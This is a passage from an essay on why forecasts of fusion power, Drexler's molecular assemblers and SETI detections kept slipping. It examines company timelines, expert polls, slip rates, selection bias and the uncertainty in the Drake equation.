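Commonwealth grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It planned to build a tokamak, SPARC, with much stronger magnets, so that a machine a small fraction of ITER's size could release more energy than it took to heat the plasma. MIT News' *MIT and newly formed company launch novel approach to fusion power* records the March 2018 timetable of magnets within three years and a power plant within 15. Dennis Whyte, who then led MIT's fusion centre, said the magnets carried the greatest uncertainties and that designing SPARC would be relatively straightforward after that.

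The magnets arrived roughly on time, so the insider forecast for them was a success. The delay came in building the machine, which was supposed to be easier. In 2022 the company still planned to finish SPARC in 2025. That date has slipped about two years in the four years since, a slip rate of about 0.5.

The planned date of the power plant has hardly moved, but the time between finishing SPARC and opening the plant has shrunk. The 2018 plan implied about eight years, from 2025 to 2033. If SPARC is finished in mid 2027 and the plant opens in 2032, the company will have about five years to learn from SPARC and build the plant. The plant's planned output has also grown, from 200 megawatts of electricity in the 2018 plan to about 400 in World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026).

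SPARC has yet to demonstrate net energy. Shankland (2026), writing for the company in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, argues that the design leaves a wide margin because it aims to produce more than ten times the energy needed to sustain the plasma, and producing slightly more than that energy would be enough for success. The argument is reasonable, since SPARC extends a kind of machine that physicists have studied for decades. But Livermore's simulations also predicted a gain of about ten, and its first campaign fell short of a gain of one by a factor of several hundred.

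Helion, based in Washington State, uses a much less familiar design that fires two rings of plasma at each other, squeezes them with magnets and tries to recover electricity directly as the plasma pushes back. In 2021 the company expected its Polaris machine to demonstrate net electricity (more than it consumes) as soon as 2024. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that Helion now aims only to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which could be any amount. Helion says the old term was poorly defined and caused confusion. It has given no new date for net electricity, so nobody can calculate a slip rate for that milestone.

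The promise to Microsoft has become vaguer too. In December 2025, Helion's website still said that Orion would produce at least 50 megawatts after an initial ramp-up, and the company had said supply would begin in 2028. By September 2026, the website said only that the plant would "begin initial operations in 2028", without explaining what that meant. Jackie Siebens, the company's public affairs director, told a conference that the plant would "in no universe" reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. She said the contract requires the plant to be connected to the grid and operating by the end of that year, but it isn't clear whether it must supply electricity by then.

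Some plasma physicists doubt that Helion's approach can work. Neuhauser describes a 2026 paper by Timothée Nicolas, who calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. Helion's design also requires the fuel nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons around them, and Karl Lackner argued in another paper that they probably can't. Helion replies that it can recover energy far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and before the fuel cools. Nicolas admits he is pessimistic about fusion companies in general. Even so, the success at Livermore is little evidence of whether Helion's very different machine will work.

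### Forecasts made while raising money

A company that needs investors has a stronger reason to give early dates than a university physicist does. Helion had raised $1.5 billion by June 2026, which Neuhauser attributes partly to its promise to deliver years ahead of its competitors. Investors can also select for early dates. If ten equally able teams give different dates and investors fund the three earliest, the surviving companies will have optimistic schedules even if no founder exaggerated. So far, vaguer promises haven't driven investors away. *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026) reports that Helion added $35 million to its latest round a week after Neuhauser's article appeared.

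Private money can also make forecasts more accurate if investors pay in stages. Commonwealth raised $1.8 billion in 2021 after its magnet had worked, so it had a strong reason to choose a milestone it could reach and outsiders could check. Outsiders cannot check a promise of electricity in the 2030s until most of the money is spent.

Outside specialists have tended to give later dates than the companies. In 2018 IEEE Spectrum suggested that Commonwealth's 15-year plan "might be a reach", since it was decades faster than other projects. An anonymous plasma physicist, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), gave SPARC a 30% chance of "getting fusion" by 2025, the year it was supposed to be finished, and 70% by 2030. The physicist defined this as getting five times as much energy out as in, either continuously or with a shot every second, which was a higher standard than the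 company's first goal.

The same physicist gave an 80% chance that somebody would meet this standard by 2035 and a 50% chance that ITER would do so by then, though ITER's new schedule rules that out. The physicist also described the earlier generation of private fusion companies as almost entirely "jokes or frauds". A specialist can therefore be optimistic about fusion and scornful of most attempts to achieve it, so doubts about one company don't rule out selection bias in forecasts about the whole field.

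The general public isn't necessarily more cautious. Shutaro Takeda, who led the review of "years away" statements and co-founded a fusion company, told Gizmodo about a poll of 4,000 people in Japan. The most common prediction for when fusion would first generate electricity was within ten years, given by 27%. Selection into the field can't explain their optimism, but many may have picked it up from the companies' forecasts.

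## Nanotechnology: forecasts of the molecular assembler

A molecular assembler is a proposed molecule-sized machine that would build products by positioning reactive molecules. The American engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Nobody has built one, and the dates that Drexler and his colleagues gave in the early 1990s have all passed. Fusion planners could check their forecasts against budgets, test machines and outside reviews. Assembler forecasters had very few such checks, so their dates depended more on personal judgement and were more open to selection bias.

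### From designed proteins to factories

Drexler's main evidence that assemblers are possible comes from living cells. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, already follows genetic instructions and joins small molecules in the specified order. Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, traces the proposal to a 1981 paper in which Drexler suggested starting with protein design. The route runs roughly as follows:

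1. Chemists design new proteins that fold into chosen shapes.
2. The proteins fit themselves together into simple machines as they jostle in water. A probe microscope, which can move single atoms with a sharp tip, might do part of this job instead.
3. These machines hold reactive molecules and bring them together at a chosen place and angle, making parts from materials stiffer than protein.
4. Engineers use the stiffer parts to build better machines, which eventually build more machines like themselves.

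The third step is the important one because, in Drexler's scheme, a molecule can react only with whatever the machine puts in front of it. In a flask, molecules collide at random, so a chemist has to choose ingredients that react mainly in the desired way.

The fourth step would make the technology cheap. *Engines of Creation* estimates that a self-copying assembler would need fewer than 150 million atoms, but allows for a billion to be conservative. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints, Drexler assumes the assembler could place a million atoms a second, so it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy also made copies, the population would double 36 times in ten hours and reach about 69 billion.

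Drexler later dropped the tiny replicators. Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* describes the new goal, set out in his book *Nanosystems* (1992), as a machine about the size of a microwave oven that would turn pure chemicals into products of diamond and sapphire. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) explained that self-copying machines had proved needlessly complex, and that a 10-kilogram factory should be able to make its own weight in products within hours. Both designs need devices that position reactive molecules reliably, but a forecast for the first such device concerns a much earlier stage than a forecast for the factory.

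### Drexler's dates and those of other forecasters

*Engines of Creation* may not have given a date. Some later readers remember a forecast of about 30 years, which would mean 2016. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who reviewed the book when it came out, took the estimate to be under fifty years and agreed with it. That period doesn't end until 2036. Ventura argues that Drexler never set a deadline, and points out that Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit answered the question of when with "No one knows" in their 1991 book.

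Drexler gave dates when people pressed him. At a Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked what advances to expect by 2010 if the field received the kind of support biotechnology had received. Drexler replied that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how fast a research programme would progress. He then gave his usual answer, that 15 years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications.

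That admission shows how little evidence there was behind any date. Physics can show that a machine would work if built without showing how long it will take to build. The economist Robin Hanson makes this point in *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias, noting that Drexler's conclusions are also consistent with technology advancing at current rates for another few centuries. Hanson guessed that the world had come about 10–30% of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's book. At a constant pace, the full development would take 90 to 270 years from the book's publication, ending between 2076 and 2256.

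In the selection model, a specialist in this field could give heavy weight to evidence about feasibility and almost none to evidence about timing. Training would then have barely changed any optimism about dates that people brought to the field.

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox who worked on designs with Drexler, told *Wired* in 1993 that real results might come in about twenty years if people made the right decisions, according to *Nanotech Engines of Hyperbole*. The Foresight Institute's *Changing the world with a nanofabricator that could make anything* collects several later forecasts, including those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the science historian James Burke.

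| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | 1992 | 15 years "would not be surprising" | 2007 |
| Merkle | 1993 | maybe 20 years, given the right decisions | 2013 |
| Drexler | 1994 | plan on 20 years for the benefits | 2014 |
| Drexler | 1994 | plan on 10 years if worried about competitors | 2004 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | most likely year for advanced nanotechnology | 2025 |
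| Burke | 2013 | kits for home "nano-fabricators" go on sale worldwide | 2040 |

Not all of these forecasts are best guesses. Drexler called both of his 1994 figures "conservative", because someone counting on a technology should assume it will come late, and someone afraid of a rival getting it should assume it will come early. Saying that 15 years wouldn't be surprising is also weaker than saying 15 years is likely.

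Kurzweil's forecast came 12 years after Merkle's and gave a date 12 years later, a slip rate of 1. Burke's came eight years after Kurzweil's and gave a date 15 years later, a rate of about 1.9. These rates are rough because the forecasts come from different people describing somewhat different machines, and Burke was an outsider. In about 2018 the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to promote the technology, asked whether the technology's arrival "always appears to be about 20 years in the future".

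Kurzweil relied on a trend instead of a research plan. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he told Congress that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, so most of it would count as nanotechnology by the 2020s. At that rate, a part 100 nanometres wide would be about 3 nanometres wide after twenty years. But the trend concerns only the size of a device's parts, so a chip with very small transistors fits it even though the chip can't assemble anything.

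### The Wired poll

In 1995 Wired magazine asked five researchers when to expect the molecular assembler.

| Researcher | Field | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Smalley | chemistry | 2000 |
| Robert Birge | chemistry | 2005 |
| J. Storrs Hall | computer science | 2010 |
| Eric Drexler | engineering | 2015 |
| Donald Brenner | materials science | 2025 |
| Mean | | 2011 |

All five dates have passed. Smalley gave the earliest date and later became the best-known opponent of assemblers. Drexler gave the second latest. The dates from Drexler and Hall, the two committed advocates, averaged 2012.5, and the other three averaged 2010. If enthusiasm for the assembler had determined the dates, the advocates' dates should have been earlier.

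Five answers can't support much of a conclusion, and all five people may have been optimists by the standards of their professions. A chemist who thought assemblers were impossible would have had no date to give, so an average of the dates would leave out that view.

They may not have meant the same device either. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990), an article in Whole Earth Review, had found experts using the word "nanotechnology" for different things. Drexler meant self-copying robots that handle matter atom by atom, a chip engineer meant making ever smaller devices with the methods of microelectronics, and a chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) meant synthetic organic chemistry, which already puts atoms into precise arrangements. The word "assembler" can also mean different things. Ventura distinguishes between a device that guides one or more chemical reactions, a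 system of many such devices that manufactures products, and a machine that copies itself. In 1995, someone thinking of a device that guides a single reaction could reasonably have said 2000, while Drexler may have had something far more capable in mind.

Smalley may also have been more hopeful then. In Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, he recalls being fascinated by *Engines of Creation* when he read it in 1991, and says it started his own work in nanotechnology. If he had left the poll after changing his mind, the average of the remaining four forecasts would have been about 2014, so losing this doubter would have made the forecast later rather than earlier.

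### An institute of believers

Drexler and Peterson, who were married, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto in 1986. According to MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999), about 150 people attended its first conference in 1989, and more than half of the talks dealt with policy, the theory of computation, social consequences or Drexler's own ideas. By November 1998 attendance had doubled, a Nobel laureate in physics gave the main address, and more than 120 participants came from university or government laboratories. But the visiting scientists mostly talked about their own experiments, and the magazine described the two groups as "floating past each other".

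Many of Drexler's followers were computer scientists, but few experimenters in chemistry, physics or materials science accepted the idea of mechanical assemblers. Merkle said that computer scientists were comfortable with it because "You can do it on a computer." It is hard to say who the specialists were, since the designers of assemblers had never built one and professional makers of molecules mostly stayed out of the discussion.

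The institute also had close ties with cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Merkle was a director of the cryonics organisation Alcor, and Drexler sat on its scientific advisory board. Someone who expects to need microscopic repair machines has a strong reason to hope that they are possible, but less reason to insist on an early date, since cryonics is meant to preserve people until the machines exist. In *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, Drexler (1985) told a life-extension meeting that he had started by asking, as an engineer, what would be possible, not by wishing to live indefinitely and then looking for a technology to provide it. That may well be true of him, but it doesn't show why other people joined.

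The separation limited technical criticism of Drexler's work. Some scientists dismissed him in a sentence, one of them calling him a "flake", and few published a technical objection before *Nanosystems* appeared in 1992. His supporters therefore had little to answer and could take the lack of detailed criticism as a good sign. Drexler told the 1998 conference that there was no real controversy, because no technical criticism he had received was valid. The audience listened politely and nobody argued. Such silence is poor evidence of agreement, since people who think an idea is hopeless rarely spend months refuting it.

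The reasons chemists did give often bore directly on the dates. George Whitesides of Harvard complained that the word "assembler" merely named something nobody knew how to make, though he granted that the devices might work if somebody built them. A reviewer for the New York Times also expected a long wait, because evolution had taken about two billion years to get from the first proteins to anything as complex as a nerve. Evolution is a bad guide to the speed of engineering, but the reviewer's guess has held up better than Drexler's dates.

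Molecular manufacturing had no outside review comparable to the 1978 fusion panel until 2006, twenty years after *Engines of Creation*, when a committee of the US National Research Council examined the calculations in *Nanosystems*. According to Drexler, the committee found that properties such as error rates and speed "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and called for experiments. This finding does not rule out molecular manufacturing or support any particular date for it.

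### The dispute with Smalley

By 2001 Smalley had won a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon and had become a leading advocate of government spending on nanotechnology. He argued in Scientific American that assemblers couldn't work because their fingers would be too fat and too sticky. A machine would have to hold every atom involved in a reaction to control it, he said, but fingers made of atoms would be too bulky to fit into so small a space, and the atoms would stick to them.

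Drexler answered in an open letter, which Baum prints with the three letters that followed. He wrote that he had never proposed fingers that grip single atoms. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours and don't need holding. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes also work without fingers.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the water would come from. Enzymes work in water, so they can't make anything that is unstable in water, and living things can't make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If Drexler meant an enzyme-like chemistry that worked without water, Smalley wanted to know what it was, since chemists hadn't found it in centuries.

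Drexler replied that the nanofactories would contain no enzymes. Small conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a dry environment and keep them away from anything else they might react with, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers could change the ingredients or the angle at which the molecules met, or pick a different target.

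By the last letter, Smalley's objection was narrower and more serious. Pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, he wrote, but usually not the intended one, because many atoms have to move in the right way at once and a robot arm controls only a few of those motions. He thought the list of reliable reactions was bound to be "very, very short". He also accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children" with stories of self-copying robots.

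Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. How many reactions would work was a question for experiments, and in 2003 neither of them had the results to answer it.

### What experimenters could do by 2026

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has now tried some of these reactions. Its researchers include Merkle and Robert Freitas, another long-standing advocate of assemblers. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. The company inverts this arrangement. Tall molecules stand on the lower surface as tools, and a flat silicon chip, where the structure is built, moves above them.

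In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms. They stripped two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a reactive spot and removed the iodine atom that capped the tool. Then they switched off the voltage and brought the chip closer in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until a bond formed. When they pulled the chip back, the bond between the carbon pair and the tool usually broke and the pair stayed on the chip. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). They made an X from nine pairs (18 atoms) and formed short chains by adding second pairs on top of earlier ones.

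The tool's success depends heavily on conditions. In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon without preparing a spot first, and it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. Often it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. The researchers then made a tool for removing silicon by replacing one germanium atom in the original with carbon and shortening its legs. The new tool succeeded in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 degrees above absolute zero instead of 4.

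These results refute the strongest version of Smalley's argument, since the reactions use no water, enzymes or fingers around each atom. They also support Drexler's reply that engineers could fix a bad reaction by changing the tool or the site. But Smalley was nearly right about the bare silicon, where the outcome was close to 50-50, and there are still few reliable reactions. So far the company has mainly added pairs of carbon atoms and removed hydrogen or silicon.

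An assembler would need far greater reliability. Cowie and colleagues built one eight-carbon pattern in four steps, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%. The chance of getting through all four without a mistake is

0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84 ≈ 0.70.

With a 93% success rate per step, a hundred consecutive steps would all succeed about once in a thousand tries. Drexler's self-copying machine would contain up to 150 million atoms. Engineers could correct some mistakes, and Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom in one case. The work is also slow because the researchers take a new image after each small movement of the chip, whereas Drexler assumed a rate of a million atoms a second.

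Other laboratories can handle more atoms. MIT (2026) announced a method for moving tens of thousands of atoms inside a material within minutes at room temperature. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has trained an AI system to manipulate individual molecules, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). Both projects aim to create materials with unusual quantum properties, not machines that build other machines. Even Ventura, who is sympathetic to Drexler, calls the molecular factory a long-term goal.

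### Why the dates were too early

The physicist Richard Jones, in Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, sorts the explanations into political, practical and conceptual ones.

Many advocates prefer the political explanation. Drexler writes that molecular manufacturing was taboo in the United States for a decade. Researchers working on fine particles and coatings had adopted the word "nanotechnology", and didn't want the public to associate them with swarms of runaway robots. He says the organisers of the government's multi-billion-dollar National Nanotechnology Initiative, set up in 2001, spent "not one dime" on his version. Hall argues similarly in *Where Is My Flying Car?*, and the advocate Chris Phoenix writes in an essay on Nanotechnology Now that the date of the first assembler depends much more on politics than on technology. Some advocates add that Drexler was counting on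 a government that could still run something like the Manhattan Project.

More money would surely have helped. The Canadian government has part-funded the work in Ottawa, which suggests what a modest programme might have achieved earlier. But Drexler joked in 1998 that he had never been turned down for a federal grant because he had never applied for one. Jones adds that a few senior Americans couldn't have stopped research in other countries, and that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is an excellent way to make a scientific career. He also asks why China hasn't built assemblers if they were easy to build. The fusion planners of 1976 attached budgets to their dates, but Drexler named no sum when he answered Gore, so nobody can work out whether the dates would have held if the work had been funded.

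Jones thinks Drexler and his followers underestimated how hard the experiments would be. In 2005 he listed six obstacles, and about twenty years later he saw little progress on them. The Ottawa results came after that assessment and count as progress, but they also support his point, because more than thirty years after Drexler spoke to Gore, the best work of this kind produces patterns of a few dozen atoms at most, close to absolute zero.

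Jones argues that Drexler drew the wrong lesson from biology. Cells prove that molecular machines are possible, but they don't work like small factories. In warm water, molecules constantly knock each other about, surfaces stick together, and a moving part stops almost as soon as the push ends. Cells exploit these conditions with parts that assemble themselves and change shape. The successes Jones points to, such as structures folded from DNA, synthetic molecular motors and the particles that deliver RNA vaccines, mostly borrow these methods from cells.

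This better explains why so many people went in another direction than why a machine in a cold vacuum should fail, because the cold removes most of the jostling. The statistician Cosma Shalizi read *Engines of Creation* in about 1990 and was convinced, but he had stopped believing by 2004. In his online notebook *Nanotechnology* (1995, revised 2026), he observes that even researchers whom Drexler inspired ended up with wetter and messier methods. He still thinks that real nanotechnology would have come later, or not at all, without the book.

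Selection bias is a more plausible contributor here than in fusion. The outside panel of 1978 largely shared the fusion researchers' confidence, whereas most chemists never shared the confidence of Drexler's circle. The planning fallacy fits less well, since Drexler was mostly forecasting what others would build and wasn't asking the government for grants. But the advocates may have been optimistic because they knew less chemistry, rather than because the field attracted optimists. Whitesides told MIT Technology Review that enthusiasm for most of these ideas had, if anything, fallen as researchers gained experience building at this scale. Ignorance would produce that pattern even if nobody had chosen the field out of optimism. The Wired poll fits neither explanation well, because two of its three earliest dates came from chemists.

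## SETI: forecasts of when a signal would be found

Forecasts about fusion and molecular assemblers concern machines that people would have to build, while SETI researchers are looking for something that either already exists or doesn't, regardless of the money or effort spent on Earth. Their forecasts claim both that other civilisations are sending out signals and that astronomers will detect one by a certain date. The first claim could be true and the second badly wrong if, for example, the nearest transmitter is too weak for our telescopes to detect.

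The best-known forecasts come from Seth Shostak, senior astronomer at the SETI Institute. Since 2003 he has repeatedly bet everyone in his audiences a cup of coffee that a signal will be found within about two dozen years.

### From the Drake equation to a date

The American astronomer Frank Drake made the first radio search in 1960, listening to two nearby stars. A year later he proposed what is now called the Drake equation, a product of factors that estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy:

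N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

- R* is the number of stars that form in the galaxy each year.
- fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars.
- fl is the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, and fi is the fraction of those on which it becomes intelligent.
- fc is the fraction of intelligent species that send out signals we could detect.
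- L is the number of years for which they keep sending them.

Astronomers can measure the first two factors fairly well, but the last four are mostly guesses. If the factors before L multiply to about one a year, N roughly equals L in years. An estimate of 10,000 civilisations then amounts to a guess that a typical one broadcasts for 10,000 years.

Shostak predicted when a signal would be found by combining guesses at the number of civilisations with the growing speed of the search. In a speech to a space congress in Bremen (*Alien life is not so far away*, 2003), he took Drake's estimate of 10,000 civilisations as the low figure and the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate of a million or more as the high one. These estimates put the nearest civilisation between 200 and 1,000 light years away, and he predicted a detection between 2014 and 2027. He set out the method in a 2004 paper in *Acta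 Astronautica*. According to Space Daily's *First Contact Within 20 Years* (2004), he assumed that computing power, which limits how fast astronomers can search, would double every 18 months until 2015 and every 36 months after that.

A simplified version of the calculation starts with 1,000 stars searched by 2004, in a galaxy of 100 billion. (Shostak said in 2009 that astronomers had looked carefully at fewer than 1,000.)

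| | Sagan: 1,000,000 civilisations | Drake: 10,000 civilisations |
|---|---|---|
| Stars per civilisation | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Increase needed from 1,000 stars | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| Doublings needed | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| Doublings by 2015 | 6.6 (all of them) | 7.3 |
| Time for the rest, at 36 months each | none | 18 years |
| Date | 2014 | 2033 |

Shostak's own dates are similar. *When Will We Find the Extraterrestrials?* (Shostak 2009) predicts success by 2015 if Sagan's figure is right and by 2027 if Drake's is. The 2027 date is earlier than the corresponding one in the table partly because Shostak counted only promising star systems, and a million of those would be enough under Drake's figure. By 2009 he also expected the 18-month doubling to last at least another couple of decades.

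Repeated doubling makes the date depend only weakly on the number of civilisations, N. Cutting N by a factor of 100 delays detection by only ten years at the faster rate, or twenty at the slower one, so Shostak could give a fairly definite date despite a hundredfold disagreement about N. By the same arithmetic, astronomers would find even a single other civilisation in the galaxy by about 2073. But the calculation assumes that at least one other civilisation exists and that every transmitter is detectable, however weak or distant.

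### Shostak's dates from 2003 to 2020

Shostak has repeated the forecast to many audiences. *A Hunt for ET in Binary Systems?* (Centauri Dreams, 2006) records the coffee bet at two talks in Ohio, and *Proof of Aliens Could Come Within 25 Years, Scientist Says* (Moskowitz, 2010) reports a similar forecast at a SETI convention. He made the bet again in a recorded talk, *ET is (probably) out there* (Shostak, 2012). In 2017 he was still counting down to the end of the Bremen bet, according to *Intelligent Aliens May Know about Us* (Scientific American). The 2020 date comes from *SETI Astronomer Bets You a Cup of Coffee* (The Debrief).

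| Year | Forecast | Latest date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | within two dozen years (bet) | 2027 |
| 2004 | within about twenty years | about 2025 |
| 2006 | within two dozen years (bet) | 2030 |
| 2009 | within two dozen years (bet) | 2033 |
| 2010 | within 25 years | 2035 |
| 2012 | within 24 years (bet) | 2036 |
| 2014 | by about 2040 | 2040 |
| 2017 | repeats the 2003 bet | 2027 |
| 2020 | by 2036 (bet) | 2036 |

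Between 2004 and 2020, the slip rate was

(2036 − 2025) / (2020 − 2004) = 11/16 ≈ 0.7.

This average combines a period when his forecast slipped with a later one when it mostly held. From 2003 to 2012 the date moved from 2027 to 2036, a slip rate of 1 (nine years in nine). He gave 2040 in 2014 but then returned to 2036, and he still held to that date in RNZ's *Scientists sense they are getting closer to discovering aliens* (2021). The 2003 bet remains open until October 2027.

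All these forecasts come from one person, so hopeful newcomers can't be the reason the date slipped, as they might be in a whole field. Shostak suggested another influence on his colleagues in 2009, when he wrote that everyone in SETI has an answer to when they will find something, and that it is "tightly correlated" with how many years they have left before retirement. He offered no data and was partly joking. If he is right, though, the dates reflect a wish to be there for the discovery, and the same person would give a later date if they were younger.

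### An objection from inside the field

Paul Shuch, who ran a members' organisation called the SETI League, thought Shostak should have known better. In *When Will We Achieve Contact?*, Shuch wrote that it is reasonable to extrapolate how many channels and stars astronomers will be able to search, but "the 'other end' of the communications link is completely out of our hands." He pointed out that Shostak had admitted in his paper to ignoring how powerful the transmitters are, how often they are switched on, and whether our telescopes cover the right frequencies.

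Like Shostak, Shuch believed that aliens exist. He pictured a universe "teeming with life", some of it technological, but unlike Shostak, he suspected that advanced civilisations might rarely communicate by radio or light. A field can therefore select strongly for people who believe in its goal, even if some of them don't believe that it is near.

Shostak replied, according to Space Daily, that he had used "the assumptions adopted by the SETI research community itself." The numbers did come from that community, which exposes the forecast to selection bias. In 2010 he again defended the range for N, 10,000 to a million, as the estimates of people who had started and worked on SETI, adding that they "may know what they're talking about." A biologist who thinks that intelligence almost never evolves would put N below 1 but would be unlikely to work on SETI, so the range leaves that opinion out.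 By 2020 Shostak was relying on a target of a million star systems, a number he said came from his gut.

Even the speed of the search is easy to overestimate. Shuch admits in *When Will We Reach India?* (2006) that in about 1994 he predicted his own network of small radio telescopes would have 5,000 stations by 2000, and it got just over a hundred. In the same essay, he called Shostak's method sound if the assumptions held. He was less patient in *Prophet Without Honor* (2014), where he noted that Shostak had been predicting for about twenty years that success was about twenty years away, and asked readers to "Notice how he keeps moving the goalpost?"

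### Whether money explains the slip

Shostak mainly attributes the delay to a lack of money. The SETI Institute planned 350 dishes for the Allen Telescope Array in northern California but had built only 42 by 2014. It shut the array down for much of 2011 because it couldn't afford to run it. Shostak said in 2014 that his forecast depended on continued funding, which was in serious trouble.

The forecast date slipped by 11 years between 2004 and 2020, and the missing dishes could account for this. The planned array had 8.3 times as many dishes as the one built. If search speed is proportional to the number of dishes, the shortfall equals about three doublings, or 4.5 to 9 years on Shostak's assumptions. If the search must detect equally faint signals, its speed grows with the square of the collecting area, and the shortfall equals about six doublings, or 9 to 18 years.

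Public money was scarce. Congress ended NASA's search in 1993, and Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, counts only 11 NASA grants for such work between 1994 and 2024, worth $4.2 million. But Shuch also saw the need for money as a motive for the forecast, because the institute was trying to pay for the array and donors would want to know when to expect results. A shortage of funds could both give searchers a reason to promise early success and later delay the search.

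A larger SETI budget would only have let astronomers examine more stars, and a fully funded search might have found sooner that the nearest million star systems are silent. Fusion planners, by contrast, could argue that a fully funded programme would have produced a power plant.

### Replacing guesses with ranges

Shostak's range for N covers a factor of 100, but Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that it should be vastly wider. (This is the same Drexler who proposed the molecular assembler.) The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between estimates of many civilisations and the fact that we see none. They attribute this conflict to using a single best guess for each factor of the Drake equation.

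"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simple example in which nine unknown factors are multiplied to get the chance that a star has a civilisation. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1, and multiplying these guesses gives one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that implies 100 civilisations, and the chance that the galaxy has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, about 21% of the simulated galaxies have no civilisations. This is because several factors are sometimes small together, which makes their product so tiny that even 100 billion stars are unlikely to produce a civilisation.

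Sandberg and colleagues then applied this method to published estimates, drawing each factor of the Drake equation at random from the values in the literature. N came out below 1 about 30% of the time, which is roughly the probability that we are alone in the galaxy. The estimates came from the research community, so even people who trust the specialists shouldn't be very surprised by an empty galaxy.

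"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" raises the probability that we are alone in the galaxy to 52% when it uses its own ranges for the terms of the Drake equation, and it puts the probability that we are alone in the observable universe at 38%. The average value of N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, was 27 million because a few draws gave enormous numbers, but the median was only 0.32. An optimist can therefore correctly quote a high average even if the galaxy is probably empty of other civilizations.

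The 52% depends mainly on how easily life begins. Shostak argues that signs of bacteria in rocks about 3.5 billion years old show that life appeared almost as soon as the Earth could support it, which suggests that it starts easily. Sandberg and colleagues reply that this is weak evidence, because intelligent observers can exist only where life began early enough for them to evolve. They let the rate at which life begins vary with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. That width is a judgement, and a biologist who knew of an easy chemical route to the first cell could reasonably narrow it. But they centred the range on a generous one origin of life per habitable planet, and with the most optimistic published values for everything else, they still got a 41% chance that N is below 1.

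If there is roughly a 52% chance that the galaxy is empty, no search could have better than about a 48% chance of finding anyone in it. Shostak's dates would then be too confident even if he was right about the speed of the search.

### How much astronomers have searched

SETI researchers usually answer doubts about the failure to find a signal by pointing out how little they have examined. In 2010 the astronomer Jill Tarter and colleagues compared the search so far to looking for fish in the oceans by examining one drinking glass of water. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) converts their calculation into a range from 0.07 millilitres to 2,100 litres of seawater, depending on how long a transmitter lasts, with a midpoint of about 0.4 litres.

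Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, made a more detailed estimate. They treated the search as a space with eight dimensions, including position in the sky, distance, frequency, signal strength and how often a signal repeats, and calculated that past surveys had covered about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of it. The same fraction of the world's oceans would be about 8,000 litres, or a small swimming pool.

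The figure depends heavily on the limits Wright and colleagues chose. The total volume grows with the fifth power of the maximum distance, but the searched part grows with roughly the third power, so doubling that distance makes the searched fraction about four times smaller. Two surveys with an Australian telescope account for over 80% of the searched volume after only a few hours of observing, because the telescope sees so much sky at once. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) objects that the calculation ignores likelihood, so much of the unsearched volume may have little or no chance of containing a signal. Wright and colleagues concede that their search space includes vast regions between the stars, and that for continuous signals from nearby stars the search is "many orders of magnitude" more complete. The swimming pool comparison is therefore good evidence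 that astronomers haven't ruled out every kind of signal, but a poor guide to their chances of having missed the most likely kinds.

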